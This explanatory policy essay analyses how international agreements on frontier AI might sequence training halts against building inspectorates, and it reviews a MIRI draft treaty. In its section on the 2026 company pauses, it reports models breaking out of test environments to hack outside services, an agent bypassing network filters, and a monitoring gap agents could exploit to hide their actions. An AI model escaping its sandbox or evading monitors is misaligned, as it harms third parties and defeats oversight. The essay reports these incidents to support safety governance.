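# How to Order Immediate Stops and Structural Reforms in International Agreements on Frontier AI

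## Immediate stops, structural reforms and why their order matters

An international agreement on frontier AI is a set of promises between governments about the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A government can keep some of these promises within days, for example by ordering companies to halt a class of training runs. Others take years. An inspectorate, for instance, needs a law, a budget, trained staff and a right of entry to data centres before it can inspect anything. A deal with both kinds of promise has to set the order in which they fall due and the conditions that link one to the next, which is called sequencing. A deal can fail over sequencing even when every party accepts every promise in it.

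Developers make a frontier model by training it, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are useful. In the first stage, pretraining, the model acquires its basic abilities from an enormous dataset. This is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Running the trained model is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the calculation done by banks of specialised chips. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, so a rule can forbid any training run above a set number of FLOP, known as a compute threshold.

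### Two kinds of obligation

An immediate stop requires a party to cease or refrain from an activity, and the party can comply within days or weeks of a decision. A ban on new training runs above a compute threshold is the obvious example. A government could also order companies to suspend a type of test, such as trials of a model's hacking skill with a live internet connection. Or it could bar them from releasing a finished model to the public or using it to build its successor.

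A structural obligation requires building or changing laws, agencies or inspection systems, which takes months or years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposes several for US federal law: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and "embedded evaluators", independent experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. An international agreement would also need a way for each government to check that the other's auditors do their job.

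### The company pauses of 2026

The closest thing to a trial of immediate stops came from the companies themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first cut off inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then let workloads resume after clearing them one by one. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

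The pause "did not halt all research", as OpenAI put it in another post. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, while the largest planned RL run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards for its next flagship model.

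OpenAI made a wider stop within the month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have access only to an offline copy of the web. The automatic cut-off did not fire, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's two conditions for lifting the pause: validating that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own defences).

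OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce the restart until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the day staff stopped the one faulty run. OpenAI decided on the wider pause afterwards, so that pause was shorter. Some restrictions outlasted the pause. The company said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident, and it is keeping frontier training off the internet until it judges its safeguards adequate, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported.

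On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cyber evaluations, after an outside contractor's test environment was left open to the internet. By then the company had halted cyber evaluations that could reach the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Reuters reported that external cyber testing of pre-release models was paused for "several weeks", and internal testing for a shorter time. Both had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed new terms for outside testers: a sealed environment, a check that it is sealed before every evaluation, and a live monitor able to end the exercise. Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Most were running again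 by 31 August, and some were still awaiting human review.

The latest stop is still in effect. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by six weeks or more, to protect the weights better against theft and work on the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). He wrote that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). UA.News reported that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future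 ones.

A frontier developer can stop a single run in hours and most of its frontier training in days, and can start again within two weeks. This speed was possible because one organisation gave the order, carried it out and decided when it had done enough. Between states, those jobs belong to different parties who do not trust each other. Treaty drafters could also borrow the companies' restart conditions, which mostly required them to build something first, such as a monitoring system or a stronger test environment. An earlier Anthropic freeze had the same design. In April the company stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty, and reinstated those only after repair.

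### Speed, reversibility, verification and cost

Immediate stops are quicker than structural reforms, even inside a single company that doesn't need legislation. Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its security in early April and moved roughly 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy, but most teams met their exit criteria only by early summer. A state also has to pass laws and recruit staff. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard.

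A government can impose a stop quickly and lift it just as quickly with a single order. This makes a stop easier to agree to, but it also gives rivals less reason to rely on it. An agency with a statute, a budget and employees is harder to abolish, so a rival can expect it to still exist next year.

Verification is the collection and assessment of evidence that a party is keeping its obligations. Stops are hard to verify because the evidence must show that something is not happening. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the pretraining run it delayed, or will see the day pretraining begins. It still accepts that something had moved, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Its confidence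 in the stop therefore rests on securities law, an existing institution that has little to do with AI.

Structural obligations are easier to observe. Outsiders can read a statute and confirm that an inspectorate exists, but they can't tell from this whether the inspectorate is any good. Companies' internal controls can likewise exist and still have weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety evaluators, reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

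Immediate stops and structural reforms burden different people. A stop affects the developer at once, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. Stops also affect customers. Anthropic suspended its latest models in June, soon after opening its Mythos model to more than 150 organisations, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that this vexed the cybersecurity and technology firms that used them. Structural reforms cost less at first, but the expense continues. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, and taxpayers would have to fund a public inspectorate.

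### Where the line blurs

Lifting a pause does not restore a developer's earlier lead if a rival has trained through it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. According to Tech Trenches, he has also said that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its several-month lead.

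The effect of a stop depends heavily on what it covers. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimated that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research and development continue in the meantime. He thinks his model somewhat underestimates the delay. The 14-day waiting period is shorter, but if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of AI-driven acceleration, the model estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates have wide uncertainty, and Amodei was discussing competitive position rather than danger, so both he and Lifland may be right. If so, a drafter could order a stop that sets a party back significantly against its rivals while adding almost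 no safety.

An immediate stop can also depend on a structural reform. If a government will not believe in a halt until inspectors confirm it, the halt is worth nothing to that government until the inspectorate exists, so an obligation that looked immediate takes as long as setting up the inspectorate. In August, Anthropic drew a related distinction between pacing inside a company, which is a series of the company's own decisions, and pacing across the field, which needs coordination between government and industry. Anthropic wrote that pacing across the field "should be legible and verifiable".

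### From signature to entry into force

A treaty adds delays of its own. Negotiators first settle a text, and representatives of each state sign it. Signature usually does not oblige a state to carry out the treaty, but under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties the state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. The state then gives its formal consent by ratifying the treaty, after any approval its constitution requires. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must agree. The treaty binds the states that have accepted it only once it enters into force, which often requires a minimum number of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which states began signing in 1996, has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states and some of them have not ratified it.

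A clause requiring an immediate halt therefore takes effect only after ratification, unless the parties provide otherwise. The Vienna Convention lets states apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force. Governments could use this to bring a stop into effect at signature and set up the inspectorate after their legislatures approve the treaty. They can also make political commitments without a treaty, which are even quicker but easier to abandon.

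### The case for each order

People who would put stops first argue that some harms are irreversible. If a system escapes human control, or a state gains a decisive advantage from one, no later institution can undo it, and institutions are slow. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei (2026) shares a milder version of this concern about time and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

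The argument for building institutions first is that a stop nobody can verify restrains only the governments that keep their word. Suppose two governments promise to halt and neither can inspect the other's data centres. If one cheats, the other falls behind. Both can foresee this, so each has a reason to cheat a little or never to sign (the next section gives the formal account). Companies have faced a similar problem. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back a commitment to pause training models that outran its ability to control them, citing the scenario of one developer pausing alone. By November, Amodei was saying that only law could ensure widespread compliance.

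The two camps disagree mainly about whether an inspectorate can be built before suspicion or cheating breaks an unverified stop. If it can, little is lost by starting with the stop. If the stop breaks sooner, the party that stopped first has lost ground, and its own public may be less willing to stop again. Lifland's position requires the stop to last a long time, since he thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary and that the US lead over China is far shorter than that.

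## Why performing first can stall a deal

Suppose governments A and B have each promised the other something, and A has already delivered. B now has what it wanted, so it gains by withholding its side unless something else depends on keeping its promise. A can work this out before it signs, so it asks B to go first, and B refuses for the same reason. Both would prefer the full exchange to no exchange, but neither will start it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a believable promise because everyone can see that it will later have a reason to break it. If A goes first anyway and B withholds, the result is asymmetric compliance, in which one party has performed more than the other. A deal can stay that way for years, as the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine did.

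### Cutting the exchange into steps

Suppose each side gains 10 when the other performs in full and loses 6 when it does so itself. If both perform, each ends up 4 better off. But if A performs first, A is down 6 and B is up 10. B would then lose 6 by performing and gain nothing more, so it keeps the 10. A foresees this and never performs, so both end up with zero.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how two parties can reduce this problem by acting in small steps. Suppose each promises a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives too, and each worries about paying first. If they divide the gifts into a series of small ones, neither ever risks more than one small gift, and the rest of the series gives each a reason to continue. *Engineering Cooperation* (Jean-Pierre and Catherine Langlois, 2001) applies game theory to phased international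 agreements. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) works out how large the steps can be when neither side can undo its own.

The rule for B is simple. At each step, B performs only if what it would save by withholding is no more than the value to it of the exchange still to come. Call the share of the deal still undone at the start of a step R, and the share exchanged in that step s. A performs its part first. If B withholds, A stops for good, and B has saved 6s. If B performs, the exchange goes on, and B can expect a net gain of 10 − 6 = 4 on everything that remains after the step, which is R − s. So B performs if

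6s ≤ 4(R − s)

Adding 4s to both sides gives 10s ≤ 4R, or s ≤ 0.4R, so a step can be at most 40% of what remains. More generally, if performance is worth v and costs c, a step can be at most 1 − c/v of what remains. This limit shrinks as c approaches v.

With every step at its largest permitted size, the exchange runs like this:

| Step | Share exchanged | Share left undone | B's saving if it withholds | Value to B of what is still to come |
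|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 24% | 36% | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 14.4% | 21.6% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 8.6% | 13.0% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 5.2% | 7.8% | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Five steps leave about 8% undone (0.6 to the fifth power). A also risks less, because it would lose 2.4 instead of 6 from a default at the first step. By the second step A has gained 1.6 and stands to lose 1.44, so from then on no default can leave it worse off than if it had never signed.

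The steps have to shrink, because a schedule of equal steps fails. If a deal is split into ten equal steps, 20% of it remains when the ninth begins. That step is half of what remains, so B withholds. A then has no reason to perform its own part of the ninth step, which makes the eighth the last, and B withholds there as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, back to the first.

In Lockwood and Thomas's model, the two sides move at the same time over an unlimited number of periods, and each values next period's gains at a fraction δ of this period's. With the numbers above, the largest step is 1 − 0.6/δ of what remains. This approaches 40% as δ approaches 1, where there is no discounting. At δ = 0.9 the step is a third, which leaves 13% undone after five steps. At δ = 0.6 or below, the two sides don't cooperate at all. A government that expects AI to settle the balance of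 power within a few years would care little about gains after that, so its δ might be close to 0.6.

The 40% rule also holds only if every unit of performance is worth the same. The final units often add little, and Lockwood and Thomas show that the series then levels off short of the best outcome, however patient the parties are. In one of their examples, where each further unit of cooperation is more burdensome than the one before and δ is 0.8, cooperation climbs towards but never passes 80% of the efficient level.

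They also assume that each side sees at once what the other has done. If A instead learns of a default one step late, B can withhold its part of one step, collect A's part of the next, and withhold its own part of that step too. Any two successive steps must then together make up at most 40% of the remainder, so each can be only about 22.5% of what is left when it begins. The parties now need ten steps to leave only 8% undone, so slow verification delays them even if nobody cheats.

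### The last step

However small the slices are, nothing follows the last one. At that point s equals R, so the condition becomes 6R ≤ 0, which is never true. B therefore withholds at the last step, A foresees this, and the deal unravels backwards, as it did with ten slices. Lockwood and Thomas avoid this problem only because their series never ends.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, thinks the problem deserves little weight in practice, because small changes to the model remove it. For example, it disappears if the parties don't both know when the last period will be. This is a fair point about relations between states, which have no end date, but it is less reassuring for a signed schedule, which usually has one.

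The remedy is to give B something else to lose. Call it K, and the condition becomes

6s ≤ 4(R − s) + K

At the last step, the outside stake K must be at least 6R, where R is the share of the deal that is left. If 7.8% is left, K must be at least 0.47, compared with 6 without slicing. Slicing cuts the required stake by more than nine-tenths, but the deal still needs an outside stake.

K can come from a continuing relationship, if B would lose trade or a later agreement by defaulting on this one. This helps least between rivals with little other business to lose. B could also leave a deposit with a third party, to be returned once B performs. Both sides must then trust the third party to hold the deposit and judge whether B has performed, and the United States and China would not easily agree on one. Other states could also impose penalties, perhaps through a snapback clause, which quickly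 restores suspended sanctions after an alleged breach. These penalties depend on whether other states are willing to bear the cost of imposing them, and a large economy can absorb heavier penalties than a small one.

In some agreements K grows without anyone adding to it. Chisik (1998) modelled trade deals in which countries specialise and sink money into capacity that is useful only with that partner. Breaking off costs more every year, so liberalisation starts slowly and then deepens. These growing steps suit a deal where performance itself creates something both sides would hate to lose, whereas the shrinking steps in Lockwood and Thomas's model suit a deal held together only by the remaining exchange. A joint inspectorate with shared staff and methods might create something both sides would hate to lose, but a halt in training probably would not.

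### Stops that renew daily, laws that arrive whole

Lockwood and Thomas had in mind actions such as destroying complex weapons, which are hard to rebuild. A ban on training runs, by contrast, is already divided into daily steps, because a government keeps or breaks it each day and its partner can answer a breach by restarting its own runs.

Fearon's model fits this case better. Two states first bargain over which of two possible deals to adopt, and then choose continuously between keeping the deal and breaking it. A state that breaks it while the other complies earns a per unit of time. Nobody notices for a period Δ, the detection lag. After that both states break the deal for ever, and each pays a cost c. The deal gives state 1 a share z of the benefits and state 2 the rest. With a discount rate r, which is high for an impatient state, state 1 keeps its word if

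rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

and state 2 if the same holds with 1 − z in place of z. In words, a deal is easier to sustain if both states are patient, detection is quick, cheating pays little, and life without the deal is costly.

Enforcement relied heavily on detection in the cases that Fearon discusses. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty practically enforced itself, because each superpower could easily tell if the other had resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere and could then resume its own. Limits on missiles had to wait for reconnaissance satellites. If one side broke a stop on AI training, the other could likewise resume its own, but it would not find out as quickly, because a training run inside a data centre is much harder to see than an atmospheric explosion.

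Being able to undo an obligation can also help sustain cooperation. In an extension of their model, Lockwood and Thomas let each side take back a small part of what it had done. This makes cheating more tempting, because the cheater can retreat further, but it also makes punishment harsher, because the victim can retreat too. When reversibility is small, the second effect is stronger, so the parties can cooperate more. Section 1 noted that a rival has little reason to rely on a stop that a single order can lift. That is true of the order taken alone, but if the rival can lift its own stop just as fast, its threat to do so gives it some reason to rely on the first stop.

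A government can report stages in passing a law, such as a published bill, a committee vote or a budget line, but its partner gains almost nothing until the law is in operation and, for example, inspectors can enter data centres. A partner that gives something in return for each stage has therefore given nearly everything before it benefits. Lockwood and Thomas consider a case in which part of the benefit arrives only when the other side has finished its whole task. They find that this part never arrives, no matter how patient the parties are. In their example, average payoffs reach 0.5, where full performance would have brought 1.5.

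The step condition implies that large indivisible obligations belong early, while much of the exchange is still ahead. Suppose B's first obligation is a law that makes up half of its side, and A has already done half of its own. B would save 3 by not passing the law and has 2 still to gain, so it needs an outside stake of at least 1. If the law came last, B would save the same 3 and have nothing left to gain, so the stake would have to be 3. But large indivisible obligations are also the slowest to carry out. If a law cannot come early, the other side has to hold back enough of its own performance to make passing the law worthwhile when the vote comes.

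A state may fail to do its part without choosing to. A government can promise to introduce a bill but often can't promise that it will pass, and to other governments a failed vote may look like bad faith. Both models leave this out by treating each state as a single actor, though Fearon acknowledges that real states are not. Under their standard punishment, in which cooperation ends permanently after one default, a single failed vote could end the agreement.

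### When one side is ahead

US companies lead Chinese ones in frontier AI. An equal freeze, in which both sides stop where they are, would preserve that lead for as long as it lasted, so China would object. The United States would object too, because it would lose more under the same rule by leaving more advanced chips idle and giving up a more valuable next model.

The example changes if performance costs the leader 8 and the follower 4, while its value to the other side stays at 10. The party that moves second is tempted to withhold, so its cost limits the size of each step. If the leader moves second, each step can cover at most 20% of what remains, and a third of the deal is still undone after five steps. If the follower moves second, each step can cover up to 60%, and five steps leave 1% undone. By this arithmetic, the leader should go first. But the leader would then lose 4.8 if the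 follower defaulted at the first 60% step, whereas a follower going first would risk only 0.8 on its 20% step. A leader might still agree to go first if the early steps were smaller than the theory allows, since it would risk 1.6 on a first step of 20%.

Relatedly, Fearon finds that the more unequal a deal between equally powerful states, the harder it is to enforce, because the state with the worse share has more reason to break it. With a = 2 and c = 1 in his formula, moving from an even split to 20–80 shortens the longest detection lag the deal can survive by about a quarter. He defines a powerful state as one that loses little if there is no deal, and such a state is less willing to accept a poor share. So a leader that thinks it can manage without an agreement will keep only one that favours it, and such an agreement needs better verification to keep the follower from breaking it.

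The leader may also prefer to wait. In a memo of June 1955, the US secretary of state John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He wrote that the greater American potential gave the United States bargaining power, "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads the memo as a decision to hold out, despite the disadvantages of waiting, in the belief that the other side would have to give way first. A government with a lead in AI could reason the same way for as long as it expected the lead to last.

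Retaliation can fail between unequal parties. Fearon points out that tit-for-tat, answering each breach in kind, works poorly when today's move changes tomorrow's balance of power. In a civil war, a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal and takes over the state may leave its opponents unable to hit back. A party that trained in secret through a freeze might likewise get so far ahead that its rival could not punish it by resuming training. It would no longer need the rest of the exchange, and the right-hand side of the step condition would be close to zero. This is the most serious doubt about applying gradual cooperation to AI, because every model above relies on the victim still having something to withhold. How serious it is depends on how large a lead a party could gain before anyone noticed.

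Companies face the same problem, as Anthropic's February 2026 retreat from its commitment to pause shows. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. Anthropic would have been moving first, and because no rival had promised anything in return, it alone would have lost ground. Under the revised policy, pausing depends on Anthropic's lead over competitors. A company that is well ahead can stop for a while without being overtaken.

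The new condition is weakest when the race is close, which is also when developers are under most pressure to cut corners. If every developer adopted it, those behind would never have to stop. Even so, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run in November without a matching promise from any rival, so the prediction that nobody will move first is too strong. That delay had a planned end, and a company can more easily accept a delay of known length than an open-ended one.

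### Haggling over the order

Several studies that Fearon cites are good evidence against making too much of cheating. They find that negotiators worry far more about who will make the next concession than about who will break the deal. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for instance, found little sign that fear of reneging hampered the economic bargain at the 1978 Bonn summit. Fearon replies that such studies cover only negotiations that took place. When governments expect that nobody could enforce a deal, they don't negotiate seriously, and the case never enters the sample. US–Soviet arms talks in the 1950s, when neither side could monitor the other well, were partly a contest for public opinion. Talks on frontier AI could become one too, so a long series of meetings would not show that the commitment problem had been solved.

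Governments also bargain over who performs first. "You first" and "we first" are two versions of the same deal, each better for one side, as in the bargaining phase of Fearon's model. Each state holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and both lose from the delay. In one of his examples, each state's preferred deal is 20% better for it than the other deal, and both states discount the future by 10% a year. In the model's least efficient outcome, they settle within a year about 63% of the time. By his formula, the average wait is one year, and it doubles if the discount rate falls to 5%, because more patient states gain more from better terms and lose less by waiting for them.

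A long relationship is the most natural remedy for the last step because it gives each side a reason to finish the deal, but it also gives each side a reason to argue longer about who starts. Fearon considers only two deals, though he concedes that states can usually split the difference. Step-by-step exchange is one way to do that, because the party that goes first risks only part of its concessions.

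Governments can sequence the admission of members as well as their obligations. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) observes that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers hope to include and grow over time. Groups normally face a trade-off between broad membership and deep cooperation, since terms that everyone will accept tend to be weak. The paper argues that admitting states in sequence greatly eases this trade-off and raises the level of cooperation the group can reach. It tests the claim on the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

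A club also puts pressure on those outside it. During the negotiations on the Single European Act, France and Germany could credibly threaten to go ahead without Britain when talks with it stalled. But Fearon notes that the risk of exclusion mainly pressures states that are not essential to an agreement. A club of smaller AI powers could set strict terms for later members, but neither the United States nor China would fear being left out of a freeze that would have little effect without it.

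## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement to halt frontier training

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a full draft of a treaty that would begin with the United States and China and admit other countries later. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The work has since appeared in conference proceedings. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the treaty's limits would be technically sufficient to forestall ASI if governments adopted them now, but concede that the political will to do so does not yet exist. The draft has fifteen articles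 with commentary, and its numbers are best guesses that experts would have to revise.

### What would have to stop

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit for post-training, which here means further training of an existing model, is 10²³ FLOP. Many older models are free to download, so governments can't stop people from using them, but they can try to prevent large modifications.

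Under the draft agreement, developers need permission for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. The developer submits its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. The code may use only techniques on an approved list, and an international technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

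These limits go further than a freeze. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States would keep some of its lead, because both countries could continue running the models they already have.

The cap is low partly because better training methods have been cutting the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap in two years would produce a model that takes about nine times as much compute today. Article VIII therefore also restricts research, including work on better general-purpose training methods, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips.

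Governments can enforce a limit on FLOP only if they know where the chips are. Article V covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are common Nvidia AI chips. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would have to bring every such cluster into declared facilities that inspectors can enter, though owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with under three hours for a cluster of 100,000, so clusters below the threshold pose little danger.

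An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus, with the United States and China as its only members at first. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, monitor training and adjust the technical limits, but each council member could veto the body's decisions.

### Deadlines and missing institutions

The articles contain these time limits:

| Article | Duty or event | Time limit |
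|---|---|---|
| III | Emergency changes to limits by the technical body's head lapse without council approval | 30 days |
| V | Locate all covered clusters and consolidate them in declared facilities | 120 days from entry into force |
| V | Give the technical body a register of covered clusters | 120 days from entry into force, then an update at least every 90 days |
| V | Give notice before moving AI chips | 14 days |
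| V | Keep clusters within reach of an international airport (a suggested standard) | 12 hours |
| X | Open a suspected site to inspectors | 24 hours from the council's call |
| XI | Acknowledge another party's complaint | 36 hours |
| XI | Answer the complaint | 5 days |
| XIV | Hold a review conference | 3 years from entry into force, then every 3 years |
| XV | Give notice of withdrawal | 12 months |

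The draft sets no date for opening the technical body, appointing its head or passing the national laws that Article IX requires. It also does not specify how the treaty would enter into force, although three of its deadlines run from the day it does.

The bans on building ASI and on training above the caps need no new institution. A government could order its companies to comply on the first day. It would also have to halt any illegal training run it discovered and not interfere with the other side's monitoring by satellite or other remote means.

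Most of the other duties depend on the technical body, and without it the result is usually a wider stop. Nobody could start a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, because there would be no approved list of techniques, so the limit on the first day would in practice be 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the headline figure. Chip factories without approved tracking would have to stop producing AI chips, and nobody could sell AI chips without the body's authorisation. Both governments would therefore have a reason to set the body up quickly, but either could withhold agreement as a bargaining tactic, since appointing its head takes consensus. A delay would probably hurt the United States more, because Nvidia, a US company, designs most AI chips, and China could use this as leverage.

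The research restrictions, by contrast, depend on the technical body's research division first sorting restricted research into "controlled" and "banned", and on national legislatures providing the penalties. Until then, researchers could carry on much as before. If the division took a year to open, better methods could weaken the training cap in the meantime.

The draft is also inconsistent about the deadline for consolidation. Article V gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but an appendix gives a slower timetable. Under that timetable, monitoring covers clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest covered clusters, those with 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, takes up to two years. By that estimate, an honest government could be in breach on day 121, and its rival could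 not easily tell whether it was slow or hiding something. The commentary on Article V considers staggered deadlines but warns that they might give states more chances to hide chips. Since most chips are in a few very large facilities, a later deadline for the smallest clusters would probably add little risk and would prevent many false alarms.

The halt comes first in the treaty's text, but much of the structural work comes before it, because even the first day's work requires a lot of preparation. Before the treaty takes effect, governments would already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, training inspectors and preparing secure sites for chips they need to move.

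### Six stages, with the halt in the fourth

Appendix C describes how governments might get from today's position to the treaty:

1. The United States and China renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips and research, publish limited information and start work on verification methods.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential systems, and warn each other before major training runs.
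3. They negotiate the training ban and the other limits, and test methods of verifying how chips are used.
4. They put the treaty into effect, including the halt.
5. Governments and researchers use the time to work on alignment and on problems such as misuse and concentration of power.
6. Governments put the solutions into practice and allow superintelligence to be built safely.

The stages have no dates, and no event or finding moves the parties from one to the next. None of the first three stages clearly requires anyone to train less.

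This is hard to reconcile with the case for halting. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, and that nobody knows where the point of no return is. They conclude that governments should set conservative limits and stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. They add that waiting makes a halt harder to enforce, because chips spread and governments may build secret data centres.

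Waiting could also make limits on training insufficient. Once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, or can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor inference too, which is more intrusive and perhaps not feasible. The draft's judgement that existing models did not obviously pose this problem dates from August 2025. Someone would need to reassess this for the models of late 2026 before relying on training limits alone.

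The reasons for staging are mostly political. In mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to accept a halt, but less demanding measures could begin at once and larger ones could follow as concern grew. Arms control has usually developed this way. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft from May 2026, adds that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or near miss. Even so, MIRI does not expect governments to go straight to the full agreement.

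The appendix calls the stages a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", although the main text presents staged implementation as part of the proposal. The appendix's description fits the argument better, because someone who believes that the next training run might be fatal has no reason to prefer three preliminary stages, except that governments will refuse anything faster.

The early stages would still be useful if opinion changed suddenly, because two governments that had already counted their chips and tested inspection methods could make a halt credible much sooner. The weakness of these stages is that they can last indefinitely. Governments could exchange disclosures for years while their companies trained larger models, without breaking any commitment in Appendix C.

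### When one side falls short

The draft protects an honest party fairly well at declared data centres. Governments must accept continuous verification there, and the technical body must give both the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered.

A government that wanted to cheat would more likely use an undeclared site. Inspectors would need a challenge inspection to enter one, which is a short-notice visit to a place that a party suspects. The Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The commentary cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model, but under that convention a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of its council votes to stop it. In the MIRI draft, the inspected country must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept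 more than 20 such visits a year.

Consensus causes the same problem after an inspection, because the council apparently could not declare either founding member in breach, or call for sanctions against it, without that member's vote. Each founding member could also veto an order from the technical body to switch off that member's chips.

A government can take most of the remaining measures alone. Each government runs its own intelligence effort, and the draft offers whistleblowers asylum and legal protection. Each side's inspectors could also refuse to approve the other's medium-sized training runs, a modest penalty that a government could impose or lift immediately. Under Article XII, a state with credible evidence of a serious violation may take "protective actions", which include cyber-sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such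 as trade restrictions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto.

The procedures may also be too slow. At the speeds the draft assumes, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days. Answering a complaint can take five of those days, and an argument over whether to allow an inspection could easily take the rest. Suspicion would also be common, since the draft estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Sales records alone could not show where those chips had gone.

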